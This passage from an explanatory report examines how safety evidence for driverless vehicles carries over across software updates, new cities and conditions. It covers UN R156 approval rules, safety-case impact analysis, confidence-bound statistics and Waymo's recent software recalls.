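### New cities, vehicles and weather

A software release's safety record may not carry over to a new location, even if the software is unchanged. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a service record as "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this is too strict. They say a record from slightly different conditions is still relevant, but it is hard to work out how much less it should count.

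Robotaxi companies rarely keep conditions the same for long. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its service in ten US cities and planned to launch in London (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Waymo also runs two generations of its ADS.

An ADS's failure rate depends on how often it meets each kind of situation, as well as on which kinds it meets. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 14% of driving situations are adverse in winter and 9% in summer, in the same city with the same software. If the ADS fails in one adverse situation in 1,000 and in one ordinary situation in 100,000, its overall failure rate is about 1.5 times as high in winter as in summer. A summer without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety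 in winter than the number of miles suggests.

Rare conditions may be missing from the record. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles of both generations, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On the day of the event, it also stopped its vehicles from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the operational design domain makes the "same conditions" premise easier to meet, because the vehicles stay in conditions where the old record applies.

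A developer can also avoid changing the software and the city at the same time, so that any new problems probably come from whichever one changed. If it changes both on the same day, its existing record covers neither the new release nor the new city.

### What a developer can test before release

Simulation lets a developer run the old and new releases through the same scenarios and look for cases that only the new one fails. This can take weeks even for simple functions. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examines five updates to cruise control and lane keeping, which can combine into 11 new configurations. Running all 224 tests once takes 59 hours of simulation, so testing every configuration would take 649 hours, or 27 days. The study therefore explores ways to order the tests so that those most likely to reveal a failure run first.

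Simulation can find only the faults that its scenarios and pass criteria expose. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the school buses before driving on, so a test that checked only whether the car stopped would have passed the faulty release.

Developers can also feed sensor data recorded on earlier drives to the new software. This works well for checking perception, because the recordings contain real rain, glare and dirt. It works less well for checking driving decisions. If the old release braked late and the new one brakes early, the car would soon be in a different position from the one in the recording, and the recorded drivers do not react to the earlier braking. The recordings also cover only places where the fleet has already driven.

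In a staged release, the developer installs the new version on part of the fleet and watches for problems before extending it. This tests the software in real traffic, but small stages can miss rare faults. Police issued 12 citations related to the school bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one every four days across the fleet. If Waymo had run the faulty release on a tenth of the fleet for a week, it could have expected about 0.16 citations, or a 15% chance of at least one. Waymo's own monitoring probably catches more events than the police do, so its chance of noticing the fault would have been higher.

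Crashes are rare, and the safer the previous version was, the more miles a new release must drive before the two can be compared. At the current rate of airbag-deployment crashes in Waymo's vehicles, a new release would have to drive about 2.3 billion miles to have the roughly 680 crashes needed to rule out a 10% increase. Developers therefore have to rely on near-misses and traffic violations, which are more frequent but only indirectly related to injuries.

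*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can remove the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. Staged release reduces the danger by keeping early exposure small.

### When an update needs a new approval

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, mainly governs how manufacturers manage software updates. It covers all updates to vehicles, whether or not they are driverless. The European Union has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

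The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. It must have procedures to determine whether an update affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval, adds or alters functions, or affects other systems needed for safe driving, and it must record the result. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier software or enter a safe state.

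Software that matters to an approval can have an identification number, the RXSWIN. The manufacturer has to change this number when an update leads to an extended or new approval. After other updates the number may stay the same, so two vehicles with the same RXSWIN may run different software. The manufacturer has to record which versions the number covers.

Under the EU's general type approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority about any change to the particulars in the approved file. The authority then decides whether to revise the file, extend the approval after further tests or require a new approval. The weak point is that the manufacturer first judges whether an update changes anything in the file. Makers of cleared medical devices and European railway companies have the same freedom to classify their own changes, and ERA's review found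 that railway companies often misused it.

This classification is especially difficult for a retrained network. The approved file may describe an ADS that detects pedestrians and yields to them. That description stays true after retraining, but the ADS may now fail to do so more or less often.

Other countries use different triggers:

| Place | What triggers a new decision | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
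| EU | A change to the approved particulars | Manufacturer, then approval authority |
| France, for an ARTS | A substantial modification, which alters the safety evaluation | Operator |
| UK | Depends on the conditions and regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not yet settled in detail |
| United States | No federal approval to renew | Manufacturer |

In the UK, the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without a request from the company.

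In the United States, a company may install a new release without NHTSA's permission, although a software fix for a safety defect counts as a recall. States can add conditions. California requires a permit and controls where a driverless fleet may operate, so it can limit expansion, but it does not approve each release.

### Tracing a change through the safety case

In a safety case, each claim about the vehicle has its own evidence. When something changes, engineers do an impact analysis. They identify the changed parts, find every claim whose evidence depends on them, and decide whether to keep that evidence, repeat the test or revise the claim.

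*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a formal analysis for checking whether a required property of an old item still holds for the new item that replaces it. The analysis has three possible results: the property still holds, it no longer holds, or the check is inconclusive. Engineers can apply the analysis to a program, a design model or the safety case itself.

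If a developer changes the code that plans braking, the sensors' vibration tests and the evidence on remote operators' training still apply. The developer has to rerun the braking tests, and also the tests for rear-end collisions, because harder braking affects the driver behind. If the developer instead retrains the perception network, then for almost every claim about other road users, the developer cannot tell whether the old evidence still applies.

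The problem is greatest for end-to-end systems, in which one network does most of the processing between the cameras and the steering. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes change impact analysis in a safety case for one such system made by the British company Wayve. The analysis still helps to organise the work, but it can save little testing of driving behaviour when nearly all of that behaviour depends on the same network.

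Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude, in safety argument templates written for a British defence laboratory, that road test evidence should come from the software version in question, and that reusing data from earlier versions is probably not feasible for machine learning components. Their template for changes also requires evidence that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the tools and infrastructure behind it are sound. A company can reuse much of that evidence for the next update.

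Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, the developer keeps revising the safety case. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard as goal-based and independent of any technology. The standard contains a catalogue of good practices and guidance on safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service.

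For a claim that vehicles stop for school buses, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 100,000 km, with a limit fixed in advance. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the developer has to investigate even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo found its fault in a similar way, when engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its vehicles passed stopped school buses. Such monitoring supports the safety case of the current release, but it starts only after the release is on the road.

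### How many of the old miles count

Statisticians have worked on how much a past record can support. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start with a system that does not change. Before it goes into service, an assessor judges the probability P that it has no fault capable of causing a mishap. If it does have such a fault, it has some unknown chance q of a mishap in each kilometre. After t kilometres without a mishap, the probability of driving another f kilometres without one is

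[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ⁺ᶠ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. The result is therefore a safe minimum, provided the assessor's P is sound.

With P = 0.9 and one million kilometres driven without a mishap, the worst value of q for the next five million is about one mishap in 2.7 million km. A much more dangerous fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a much rarer one would probably cause none over that distance. With this q, the formula gives a 94% probability of no mishap in those five million km, and most of that comes from the 90% the assessor started with.

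Bishop and colleagues use this to control how fast a fleet grows. If a record supports five times its own distance, a fleet of constant size can rely on one clean year for the next five. If vehicles join at a steady rate, that record lasts only about 1.45 more years, because the growing fleet covers the distance sooner.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of a mishap stays the same throughout.
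- Future trips resemble past ones, and a mishap on one does not affect the chance of a mishap on another.
- No mishap has happened. A single one destroys the confidence gained.
- P is substantial. This is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a truck in a mine, but not for a robotaxi that depends on machine learning.

For a robotaxi, the assessor can instead estimate the probability that the mishap rate is below a very small value, although this works only for early, limited driving. Any software update breaks the first assumption. Bishop and colleagues accept that their model would apply only between updates, unless the developer can convincingly show that an update does not reduce safety.

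Salako and colleagues express this condition as a number, φ, which is the assessor's confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Their example is a vehicle moving from one city to another, but the same mathematics applies to a new software version. The requirement is at most one fatal event in 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile), roughly the American average. The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets a design goal 100 times stricter, 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Without a driving record from the old version, the new one would need to drive 75.5 million miles without a fatal event to make the assessor 95% confident that it meets the requirement.

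The next table applies their formula with φ = 95%, before the new version has driven at all:

| Miles by the old version without a fatal event | Minimum confidence that the new version meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% |
| 75.5 million | 92.0% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86.2% |

The old version's clean record strengthens the safety case for the new version at first, then weakens it as the miles accumulate. An assessor who is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one leaves a 5% chance that it is worse, and in the worst case the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is unsafe. Ten billion clean miles make it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, because a version that only just met the design goal would have had about one fatal event by then. The assessor's stated beliefs don't imply that the new version is nearly perfect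 too.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger assumption. The assessor must be φ confident that the new version is no worse, however safe the old one really was. If the old version has an unlimited clean record and the new one has driven n clean miles, the minimum confidence in the new version is

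φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where ε is the design goal and p is the requirement.

With n = 0 this equals φ. So however long the old version's record is, an assessor cannot be more confident in an untried update than in the claim that the update does no harm. If φ is 95% and the regulator wants 99% confidence, the new version needs about 167 million clean miles of its own. Without any old record it would need about 242 million, so even an unlimited record reduces the required driving by less than a third.

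The value of φ therefore matters more than the number of old miles. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have done harm. A high value is easiest to defend if the update adds an independent monitor that can only make the vehicle safer, since the new version should then fail in fewer situations than the old one. By contrast, retraining a network may fix 100 failures and cause 20 new ones elsewhere, and the developer has to estimate both numbers from tests.

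Confidence also declines over many updates. If each of 20 releases has an independent 95% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that none made things worse is only 36%. Some releases will make up for earlier losses, but the developer cannot rely on this. Comparing every release with a fixed version as well as its predecessor, as in the FDA's example of a change control plan, would reveal gradual drift.

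In an example from the 2026 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer scenarios, although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no harder. The software does not change in that example, and the paper leaves updates for future work. Regulators do not yet have an established formula for transferring miles from one retrained ADS to the next.

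### Faults that updates add and remove

An update introduced the school bus fault, but other faults pass unnoticed from one release to the next. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Six vehicles drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the filing does not link the fault to one release. Comparing two releases would not have revealed the fault if both had it.

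Software repairs can also fail. Waymo had installed its school bus fix on all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

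The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten, the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the query is not a finding against the company. But the fix should have removed a known cause, so the later incidents mean that it was incomplete or that the vehicles had another fault.

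The freeway repair raises the same doubt. All driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June 2026. In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after three vehicles drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where someone directs traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488. Bishop and colleagues had warned that repairs to a machine learning system may only make its failure rate go up and down.

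There are still strong reasons to update often. A conventional recall depends on owners taking their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its vehicles and can change them all. It decided on the school bus fix on 30 October and had it on every affected vehicle 18 days later. After the flooded road incident, it restricted the whole fleet on the same day. One robotaxi's mistake can lead to a correction in thousands, whereas other drivers learn little from one human driver's mistake.

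Some repairs also reach the road months before the recall paperwork. Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) on 12 May 2025, six months after the software release of 7 November 2024. The recall concerns 1,212 vehicles with software older than that release.

A full approval procedure for each update would delay such repairs. A substantial change to a French metro usually takes five months to approve. If the school bus fix had taken that long, Waymo's vehicles could have received about 35 more citations at the autumn's rate. The same procedure might also have stopped the August release that caused the fault, but only if a reviewer had thought to test how long the car stayed behind a bus.

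An update sent to the whole fleet can spread a new fault to every vehicle as quickly as it spreads a repair. Operators can often act quickly without relying on new software. They can withdraw vehicles from certain roads or weather, as Waymo did after the flood, or return to the previous release, whose safety record still applies if conditions have not changed. Returning to it also brings back every fault that the newer release had fixed. But these steps need much less new evidence than a retrained network does, so a regulator could allow them immediately and still require tests and a staged release before the next version reaches the whole fleet.
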